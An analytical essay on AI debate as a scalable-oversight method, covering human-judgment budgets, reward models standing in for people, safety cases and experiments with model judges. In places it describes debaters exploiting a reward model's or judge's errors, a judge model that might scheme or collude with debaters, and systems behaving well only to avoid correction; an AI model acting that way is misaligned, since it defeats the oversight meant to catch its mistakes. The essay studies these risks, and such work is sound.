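Self-play adds new information about people only when the judge consults a person. Otherwise, two copies of a model argue from the same pretrained knowledge. If 60% of lawyers approve a certain kind of clause but both copies estimate 90%, B won't object to A's figure, and the mistake can persist through any number of debates.

If B sometimes objects at random, it will win these disputes, and training will reinforce objections to this kind of clause. Trainers could also send a random sample of undisputed questions to people. Detecting an error of 30 points would take about 90 answers to one question, and detecting an error of one point would take about 78,000. Either way, people have to answer questions that two well-informed debaters would never have brought to the judge.

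### Models that answer in place of people

The judge's queries do not have to go to people either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that current training methods usually fit a reward model, which learns to approximate human judgments from a limited number of samples. They conclude that the judge's oracle is likely to be flawed in practice.

The Lipschitz bound on the effect of A's undetected lies also applies to replacing people with a reward model R. If R's probability of answering yes is within 1/d of the human probability on every question, the replacement changes the verdict's probability by at most K/d, or 1/150.

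A can also misreport R's probabilities by up to 1/d without being caught, so the answers the debate effectively uses can differ from human ones by 2/d. This raises a liar's maximum chance of success from 40% to 40.7% and lowers the honest side's guaranteed chance from 63.4% to 62.7%. The debaters' task becomes easier because they can consult R directly instead of predicting human judgments.

The required accuracy depends heavily on K. In the table, a shift of 1/6 is enough to make a program that accepts true claims two-thirds of the time accept them only half the time.

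| Program | K | Largest error for a shift of at most 1/150 | Error that could shift the verdict by 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion depends on one study | 1 | 0.67 points | 17 points |
| Majority vote, 80% yes | 3.2 | 0.21 points | 5.2 points |
| All 2,000 clauses must pass, majority of 21 opinions each | 8.6 | 0.08 points | 1.9 points |
| Majority vote, 50.22% yes | 78 | 0.009 points | 0.2 points |
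| All 2,000 clauses must pass, one opinion each | 1,650 | 0.0004 points | 0.01 points |

Experiments suggest that language models acting as judges are not this close to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares human and model judges in debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although that drop could be due to chance (p = .068). The two models started almost equal and ended 11 points apart, so they can't both be good substitutes for the same people.

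Questions on which people disagree may be especially hard for model judges. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested language models on such questions and found that they were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but much more likely to take a side as judges or debaters. If people are evenly split on a question, an accurate substitute for their judgment has to answer yes about half the time, so a model that always gives the same answer is off by 50 percentage points.

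### The debaters choose the questions

The bound of K/d applies only if the reward model is accurate on every question, and a good average score on a test set is weak evidence of that. For example, a reward model that matches people exactly on 99.9% of questions and is off by 50 points on the rest has an average error of 0.05 points. That would be low enough for most of the programs in the table, but the Lipschitz condition uses the largest error, which is 50 points.

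Debaters can search for that error. When A drafts the contract, it also writes the text of most questions about it. If each new wording of a bad clause has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the reward model, A has a 63% chance of finding one that works in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. A dishonest B can likewise search a sound contract for clauses that the reward model wrongly rejects. Neither debater has to plan this, because training reinforces any behavior that wins debates.

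Human judges have the same weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A developer can retrain the reward model on new human answers to the questions debates now reach, but then the debaters adapt again.

### Progress on approximate oracles

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works when the debaters' predictions are only approximately right, or when the judge's oracle is wrong on some questions. Those questions could be an arbitrary subset of limited size or a random subset. Their proof still holds with small errors on every question, but large errors on a few questions are harder to handle.

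*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) later relaxed the requirement for one debater. In its protocol, B needs only probabilities that A can't distinguish from the truth, though an honest A still has to know the answers.

For the judge's side, the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues gives a partial answer, because an ε-robust program reaches the right verdict even if people are wrong about a share ε of its questions. A contract check that requires all 2,000 clauses to pass has no such tolerance. If people are consistently wrong about a random 1% of clauses, M accepts a sound contract about two times in a billion. Asking about the same clause again doesn't help, because people give the same wrong answer.

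*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) builds human error into its guarantee for a person questioning a single model. Anyone applying it has to supply two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. With rates of 10% and 5%, a false claim passes one check at most 15% of the time. If errors are independent, it passes five checks at most about once in 13,000 times. If the person makes the same mistake in every check, five checks are no more likely than one to catch the false claim.

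The debate protocols of 2026 still mostly assume exact access to human judgment. Holland and colleagues keep the stochastic oracle, and in the protocol of Li and colleagues an honest A can lose by mispredicting one answer. Li and colleagues argue that, to handle less stable arguments, theorists will have to relax the black-box assumption by giving protocols more information about how people judge. An approximate oracle, by contrast, gives debaters less information. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment. A protocol could exploit the code of a reward model, but it would then verify the model's verdict, which may differ from the human one.

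### Mistakes that people share

Asking more people reduces the noise from random disagreement, but it can make a shared mistake worse. Suppose a clause contains a trap that 70% of lawyers miss. A majority vote of 21 lawyers misses it 97% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 misses it more than 99.99% of the time. Taking more opinions per clause lowers K, but here it also makes the program almost certain to accept a bad contract.

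*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* takes an example from Robert Caro's biography of the New York official Robert Moses. Moses drafted laws that gave him enormous power, and state legislators passed them without realizing how much power they granted. Polling more legislators would not have exposed the problem. The post suggests involving an equally skilled opponent in the drafting. That would help if the opponent could point to a phrase and explain its effect in a way legislators understood. If they still misjudged the phrase, the debate would reach the wrong verdict.

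Shared mistakes may matter more as AI systems improve. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models become more capable. Without that advantage, evaluators have less knowledge to offset their own biases, which Recchia and colleagues identify as a source of systematic error.

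### Letting B overrule some human answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a change to the protocol. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, measured over some distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones. B may then choose a rule that rejects at most a share ε of the questions in μ. When the debate asks a person a rejected question, B can replace the person's answer with any other. If both sides have unlimited computing power, A can win exactly when it has an argument that survives errors in any share ε of the answers. Irving is less confident about what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

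In the drug example, 200 of the 300 trials are favorable, and A needs more than 150. If μ consists of these 300 questions and ε is 5%, B can overturn 15 answers, which leaves 185, and A still wins. If people had also wrongly rejected 15 favorable trials, A would still win with the remaining 170. For a contract in which every clause must pass, B can win by overturning one answer. The change therefore makes A's victories more trustworthy, but it also makes A lose with many sound arguments.

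The choice of μ matters as much as ε. If μ covers a million ordinary questions, the 300 trials make up 0.03% of them, and B could overturn every answer in the debate. Wei Dai raised this objection in a comment on the post, using questions about whether computer programs halt. Conversely, people may be right about 99% of ordinary questions while the debaters steer toward the other 1%. Irving therefore distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters bring to them. Trainers can always observe the second distribution, but they would still have to assume that people are right about nearly all of it.

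B's rule is too large to write out, so the UK AISI version of the post suggests storing it in a snapshot of B, called Cliff, taken at the start. The protocol asks Cliff whether to reject each question and restores the snapshot every time, so Cliff's answers can't depend on one another. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff rejects too many. None of this requires human answers. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which questions might matter, and Irving acknowledges this could be very hard.

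Wei Dai also asked how anyone could verify ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the task can tolerate, but not whether people make fewer errors than that.

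### The safety case's condition on human input

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists "good human input" among the conditions for a safety case based on debate. Human answers, or a model's simulation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough over the relevant questions. The version UK AISI posted online splits this into two claims, that people's systematic error relative to reality is bounded and that the simulation's systematic error relative to people is bounded. If each error affects at most 1% of questions, the simulation is wrong on at most 2%. Buhl and colleagues set random errors aside because they expect these to average out during training.

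For the first claim, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates and comparisons with known answers in fields such as mathematics, though people's reliability there may not carry over to other fields. Where answers are unknown, researchers can check for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how low the error has to be. The main threat to the second claim is a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Since the judge model need not be superhuman, developers might be able to show that it lacks the ability to scheme. Buhl and colleagues leave open whether this would work for very capable judge models.

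They propose giving people better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. UK AISI's research agenda adds the problem of how to weight people's responses. In the trap example, giving more weight to the 30% of lawyers who notice the trap would correct the verdict, but trainers would first have to identify those lawyers, perhaps with test contracts containing known traps.

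Buhl and colleagues also limit the damage from remaining errors by restricting their sketch to an AI system doing AI research inside a company, on questions without value judgments, in a setting where a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster. Even so, they expect good human input to be one of the hardest conditions to satisfy.

A developer could test the condition by drawing 300 questions at random from those that debates put to human judges and having a panel of experts answer them again without time pressure. If the panel found no mistakes in the original answers, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. The test would miss any mistake the panel shared, and the developer would have to repeat it whenever further training changed which questions the debaters ask.

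## From queries per debate to a training budget

Even if people answer well enough, a developer has to pay for their answers over a whole training run. The total is a product of four factors:

human answers = debates × share of debates that reach a person × questions per judged debate × answers per question

(Figures below that name no source are own working.)

The theorems bound the last two factors. In noise-free debate and in prover-estimator debate, a person answers one question once. In the noisy protocol, one question goes to about 20 million people if K = 1 and nobody improves the published constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that training can scale to arbitrarily complex computations with a bounded number of human judgments. The number is bounded for each debate, but the theorems do not bound how many debates it takes to learn the honest strategy.

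The share of debates that reach a person is also mostly unknown. In prover-estimator debate it is 100%, because every debate ends with a human answer. In the noisy protocol, it depends on how often B aborts over a question to the oracle. B could do this almost never, or in most of the debates it is losing.

### A budget for 100,000 debates

The table assumes 100,000 training debates and five minutes per human answer. For noise-free cross-examination, it assumes the worst case, where every dispute is about a human judgment. For the noisy protocol, it assumes that K = 1 and that B aborts over a question to the oracle in 5% of debates. For the tightened version, it assumes d = 10K and near-exact debaters. For prover-estimator debate, it assumes that A splits the claim ten times.

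The last column shows how clearly the rewards favor honesty. It divides the honest side's guaranteed advantage in average payoff by the standard error of an average over all 100,000 debates. The advantage is easy to detect when this ratio is well above 3 and too small to distinguish from noise when it is below 1.

| Protocol | Debates that reach a person | Answers in each | Total answers | Hours | Advantage in standard errors |
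|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free cross-examination | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 8,300 | No noise |
| Noisy, published constants | 5,000 | 19.9 million | 99 billion | 8.3 billion | 150 |
| Noisy, tightened constants | 5,000 | 920 | 4.6 million | 384,000 | 130 |
| Prover-estimator, ρ = 1.1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 8,300 | 110 |
| Prover-estimator, ρ = 2 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 8,300 | 0.15 |

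The two prover-estimator rows cost the same, but only the first gives a usable signal. An honest A's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 0.35 for ρ = 1.1 and 0.0005 for ρ = 2. In the second case, the developer would pay for four working years of lawyers' time and still couldn't tell from the average payoff whether A had gained by being honest.

The 5% abort rate is a guess, and the noisy totals are proportional to it. If B aborted in half of all debates early in training, the tightened protocol would need 46 million answers. It would average less than one answer per debate only if B aborted over a human judgment in fewer than about one debate in 920. A small penalty for failed aborts could therefore save more human time than further work on the constants.

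The table omits debate query complexity because that measure counts the bits the judge reads, and a 23-bit check may involve one human answer or none.

Suppose a lawyer costs $120 an hour, so a five-minute answer costs $10. The 100,000 answers then cost $1 million, the tightened noisy protocol costs $46 million, and the published one costs about a trillion dollars. If the questions were simple enough for a rater paid $30 an hour to answer in one minute, each total would be one-twentieth as much. The tightened protocol would then cost $2.3 million, which a large AI company could afford, but the published one would still cost about $50 billion.

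Debate budgets can be compared with those for ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF methods, and its baseline uses up to 200,000 choices. A budget of 100,000 answers is half of that, and 4.6 million is 23 times as much. The comparison is rough because the paper's choices came from a simulator built on a large reward model, and because comparing two chatbot responses may take more or less time than judging a clause.

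### Many answers at once, or one answer many times

The noisy protocol needs many human judgments because the judge runs a threshold test on A's reported probability and must collect enough answers to make a mistake unlikely. Prover-estimator debate instead scores a bet against a single answer, which gives a reward that is very noisy but correct on average.

Suppose A reports that 75% of people would see a flaw in a caffeine study, and the true figure is 60%. B bets that 75% is too high. One person answers, and B receives 0.75 minus the answer, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. B gains 0.75 in 40% of cases and loses 0.25 in the other 60%, for an average gain of 0.15, which equals A's error. If 75% had been right, B's average gain would have been zero. Although B is right, it loses this bet more often than it wins, so one result is weak evidence. Over 100 such debates, the average gain is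 about three standard errors above zero.

The noisy protocol could use bets of this kind too. Suppose A shifts every report by δ, which can move the verdict's probability by up to Kδ. If B can bet on one report at a stake of 2K and the debate then runs to its end, A loses 2Kδ on the bet and gains at most Kδ on the verdict, so lying doesn't pay on average. An honest A loses nothing on average. (This covers only a uniform shift. A proof for lies that vary from step to step would need more care, because B can bet only on questions that actually come up.)

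The factor of K² moves from the number of answers per question to the number of debates. With a stake of 2K, a bet on an evenly split question has a standard deviation of about K. A lie that moves the verdict by 1/6 loses A a net 1/6 per debate on average, so it takes about 36K² debates for that loss to equal one standard error. A well-designed threshold test reaches a 2% error rate with about 150K² answers in a single debate, and matching that rate takes about 600K² debates with one answer each.

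This tradeoff is good for training, which averages over many debates anyway. With K = 10 and 100,000 debates, even an efficient threshold test needs 15,000 answers per dispute, or 75 million in total if B aborts in 5% of debates. Bets need one answer per debate, or 100,000 in total, and the liar's net loss is still about five standard errors from zero. The answers also cover 100,000 different disputes instead of 5,000.

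Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a lower count for prover-estimator debate than the one in the table. They write that a trainer needs only O(ρ^d) debates to get a non-trivial signal, compared with q^d for recursive debate in which B picks one of q subclaims at random. For ρ = 2 and d = 10, ρ^d is about 1,000, but detecting the honest reward against payoffs with a variance of 1 takes about 4 million debates, as calculated earlier.

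Both numbers can be right, because they apply to different kinds of noise. If the payoff is almost exactly zero in most debates and 1 in about one in ρ^d, the variance is also about 1/ρ^d, and the number of debates needed falls from about ρ^(2d) to about ρ^d. This happens if B is nearly always certain and correct, and A occasionally catches it in a large error. If B is often unsure about the final question, the payoff of every debate is noisy and the larger number applies. A developer could find out which case holds by measuring the variance of the payoffs in a few thousand debates before committing to a budget.

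### How many debates it takes to learn

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to bounding the first factor. (This is a different team from the one behind the single-prover proofs.) The paper treats debate as a game that two players repeat for T rounds, each choosing one of N actions per round. A player's regret is how much more total payoff it would have earned by playing the best single action, chosen in hindsight, in every round. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret per round shrinks to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

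The players in their model can achieve a regret of order √(T ln N), so the average regret per round is about √(ln N / T). Bringing it below ε takes about

T = (ln N)/ε²

rounds, leaving out a constant. If an action is a statement of n bits, N is 2ⁿ. For n = 1,000, which is about 125 characters of text, ln N is 693. An average regret of 0.1 then takes about 69,000 judged rounds, and 0.01 takes 6.9 million. The logarithm is what makes this feasible, since there are far more possible statements than atoms in the universe.

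By the same formula, training needs many more rounds when the honest reward is small. For prover-estimator debate with ρ = 2 and ten splits, A's regret would have to fall below 1/2,048 before the bound showed that training had found the reward. With n = 1,000, that takes about 2.9 billion rounds.

These numbers shouldn't be read as a forecast, partly because N grows very quickly once a debate has several turns. An action then has to specify a reply to everything the opponent might say, and with 1,000-bit statements there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible openings. Counting the possible settings of a model's weights instead gives a smaller but still enormous N. For a billion weights of 16 bits each, ln N is about 11 billion, and an average regret of 0.1 would take about a trillion rounds. Real training takes far fewer because models with similar weights behave alike, which the bound ignores.

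The other is more serious for a count of human answers. The players in the model can call an optimization oracle, which finds the action that would have done best against everything the opponent has played so far. Chen and colleagues assume that each call takes one unit of time, but to find that action, the oracle needs the judge's verdict on arguments that nobody made. With 1,000 possible arguments and 100 rounds played, it compares 100,000 possible verdicts, and the judge has given only 100 of them.

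If people had to supply the missing verdicts, the saving would disappear. A learner that sees only the verdict on its own move has a worst-case regret of order √(TN), a standard result for bandit problems. With 1,000 possible arguments and an average regret of 0.1, it would need about 100,000 judged rounds instead of about 700. The regret bound that gives 700 rounds therefore assumes that the debaters can predict the judge, as the query counts do. It limits the number of rounds played, not the number of human judgments needed to make those predictions accurate.

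The oracle also has to be slightly random. If it always returns the exact best response, an efficient player can't in general achieve regret that grows more slowly than √N. Adding random noise to each action's score before picking the best one removes this limit. Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 100 reading questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. When they added noise to the scores the debaters saw and to the debaters' choice of words, the judge picked the correct answer more often (p = .045, one-tailed). They didn't train any debaters, so the experiment provides no evidence about T.

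*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives a bound for ordinary RLHF that depends more directly on the amount of human feedback. For a learner that collects new preference data as it goes, it proves a regret bound of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where the parameter β > 0 balances higher reward against staying close to the original model. With β = 1, the bound on average regret falls as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much feedback. Halving the average regret bound in the model with the optimization oracle takes four times as many rounds.

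All of these results assume a learning method that is guaranteed to work, and gradient descent on a language model has no such guarantee. In its safety case sketch, UK AISI cites a result about leader-and-follower games as weak evidence that training can be efficient: an equilibrium can be computed in linear time if the game is small enough to write out as a table. Debate is too large for that, and UK AISI lists unfavorable constants or exponents as a reason for doubt. For example, a model may know something through heuristics but need a long time to learn to argue for it step by step.

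Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with the prover-estimator protocol but failed. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model on reading questions, with larger models in place of the human oracle. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round. The debaters settled on degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

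Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training. That conclusion seems too strong for an experiment with such a small model. Without training, the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained it to match the oracle's labels, whereas the protocol rewards it for beating the prover. But the result shows that a budget can run out before honest play emerges, and that multiplying the four factors gives the budget a run uses, whether or not it succeeds.

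### Judging fewer debates

A developer might send only a random tenth of debates to people, choosing them after each debate ends so that the debaters can't tell which ones will be judged. This alone doesn't reduce the number of human answers needed. To keep the average payoffs the same, the trainer has to multiply the payoffs from judged debates by ten, which makes the variance about ten times larger. Training then needs about ten times as many debates for the same precision.

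Having people judge a random sample of debates helps if a model scores all of them. The trainer averages the model's scores over all debates, then corrects that average by the model's mean error on the debates people judged, so the model's errors don't bias the result. Suppose people judge 10,000 of 100,000 debates. If the model agrees with them 90% of the time, the corrected average is about as precise as 20,000 human verdicts. With 99% agreement, it is as precise as about 70,000.

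A trainer can also choose which cases people see. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines random exploration with experimental design methods to pick informative comparisons, and it updates the learner rarely to reduce the work for human annotators. Asghari and colleagues tested a similar approach at a larger scale, training a language model with nine billion parameters and comparing several ways of using the same kind of feedback.

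In the baseline, the original language model writes all the response pairs, and a simulated human chooses the better response in each. The trainers fit a reward model to these choices, then optimize the language model against it. In the best method, the trainers update both models after every 64 choices. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicts which response in each pair a person would prefer. The simulated human then judges the pair on which the predictions vary most. With this method, fewer than 20,000 choices worked as well as 200,000 in the baseline.

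Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices with their methods would match a billion with the baseline, a 1,000-fold gain. That figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data. The tenfold gain is better supported. However, the simulated human was a reward model, and real people's choices may be less regular and harder to learn. Asghari and colleagues mention debate as a form of feedback to which their methods could apply.

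Part of the gain comes from using each answer more than once. For every 64 choices, their online method updates the language model on 512 ordered response pairs, or eight per choice, and the reward model scores the pairs that nobody judged. In debate, the simplest form of reuse is to store answers. If 5,000 disputes in the tightened noisy protocol concern only 500 different questions, storing one estimate per question reduces the number of answers needed from 4.6 million to 460,000.

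Debaters can exploit mistakes in stored answers, just as they can exploit a learned judge's mistakes. A reward model can be confident and wrong, so asking people about the cases where it is most uncertain can miss some of these mistakes. People should therefore also answer questions from some randomly chosen debates, even if those answers improve the reward model less.

### Paying once or paying forever

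Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that human judgments stop when training ends. If so, the total number of judgments is fixed, and the number per question falls as the system answers more questions. For example, a system that trains on 100,000 human judgments and then answers ten million questions has used one judgment for every 100 questions.

UK AISI's sketch relies on continuing to train the system during deployment, because it may behave differently on new tasks or may have behaved well in training only to avoid correction. Every answer or action goes through a debate, and the developer regularly retrains the system with the same rewards as before. The budget of human judgments therefore becomes a daily rate for as long as the system runs.

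Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions a day. If every debate used one human answer, the developer would need 833 hours of lawyers' time a day, or about 100 full-time lawyers. If lawyers judged a random 1% of debates and a model judged the rest, one lawyer could do it. With the tightened noisy protocol and aborts in 5% of debates, the developer would need 460,000 answers a day, or about 4,800 lawyers.

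In the sketch, a simulated human judge decides these debates, so people are needed only to build and check the simulation. This removes most of the daily human labor, but checking must continue after training because the debates will reach new questions as the system's work changes. A developer who wants to notice within a week that the judge model's error rate has risen from 1% to 3% needs roughly 500 randomly chosen human answers a week. At five minutes each, that is about 40 hours, or one more full-time job.

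Research papers that the system produces get a stricter check. The developer trains a version of the model to assess papers. This version debates each paper n times, and people use the paper only if it passes every time. If a person spent five minutes answering one question in each of ten debates, checking a paper would take 50 minutes of human time, much less than the one to two weeks of human labor that UK AISI expects the paper to replace.

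### Experiments in which models do the judging

Current experiments usually use no human judgments. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, published one such experiment in 2026. Its researchers wanted to know how training would change the debaters without paying for full training runs, so they used best-of-n selection, which means sampling many outputs and keeping those that score best.

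For each question, a proposer wrote 50 solutions, a critic wrote 50 attacks on each solution, and the proposer wrote 20 rebuttals to each attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides in the main experiments. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and gave a probability that the solution was correct. From this tree of about 50,000 exchanges, the researchers calculated which solutions the proposer would submit if it picked the best of n, and which attacks the critic would choose if it did the same.

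The researchers used 28 questions drawn from programming problems, visual puzzles and mathematical theorems to prove in Lean. Sonnet 4.6 had solved each in at most 60% of its attempts. A program can check the answers to all of them, so the researchers could measure whether the proposer became more accurate or only more convincing.

Without a critic, selection raised the proposer's accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. There, the proposer won the judge's approval more often because it was exploiting the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic reduced the exploitation on the programming and Lean problems. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more thinking tokens helped more than debate did.

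Choosing the strongest attacks made almost no difference to accuracy on average. If this held in training, a developer could leave the critic fixed and skip the debates used to train it. Those debates would be five-sixths of the total if there were five critic updates for every proposer update and each update used the same number of debates. The same finding would also weaken the case for self-play, although the theory of prover-estimator debate requires a B that responds well to A's current strategy. Arcadia Alignment calls its result inconclusive because the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small benefit, and because a proposer under more pressure might need a stronger opponent.

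The experiment also reduces noise by combining the judge's verdicts on up to 1,000 exchanges into each solution's score. In a training run, a person who judged one exchange per solution would give a much noisier reward. According to a follow-up comment on the post, most of the benefit of extra critiques comes from this averaging, and little comes from picking the harshest ones.

One published exchange shows how a model judge can be right for a bad reason. The proposer's program used a guessed formula for how long a random walk takes to visit every point on a star-shaped network. The critique that fully convinced the judge tested the formula on a network with two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and said the correct answer was 4. The correct answer is 5, because the first step from the center reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average.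 The formula was wrong, as the critic claimed, but the critic's answer was wrong too, and the judge either missed that error or didn't penalize it.

The costs explain why people weren't involved. According to Arcadia Alignment, generating the arguments cost about $500 per question, or about one cent for each solution, attack or rebuttal. Judging them cost about $3 per question, or about 0.006 cents per verdict. At five minutes per verdict, a person would need more than two working years to judge the exchanges for a single question. At these prices, it also makes sense to spread human answers over many debates, because an exchange with one solution, one attack and one rebuttal costs about three cents, while a lawyer's answer costs $10 on the assumption above. Debates with a full written transcript would cost more.

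Cheap verdicts are useful only if the judge is good enough. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate improved on consultancy (a single model arguing for one answer) only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Judges above that level included Claude Opus 4.5, which judged debates by the slightly stronger Opus 4.6. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an earlier judge that was too easy to persuade and believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. The talk also describes follow-up work that trained a better-calibrated judge.

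A developer who relies on such a judge needs human time to train it and check it against people. Collecting a random sample of 1,000 human verdicts from current debates would take about 83 hours, and would give the judge's rate of disagreement with people to within about 3 percentage points.
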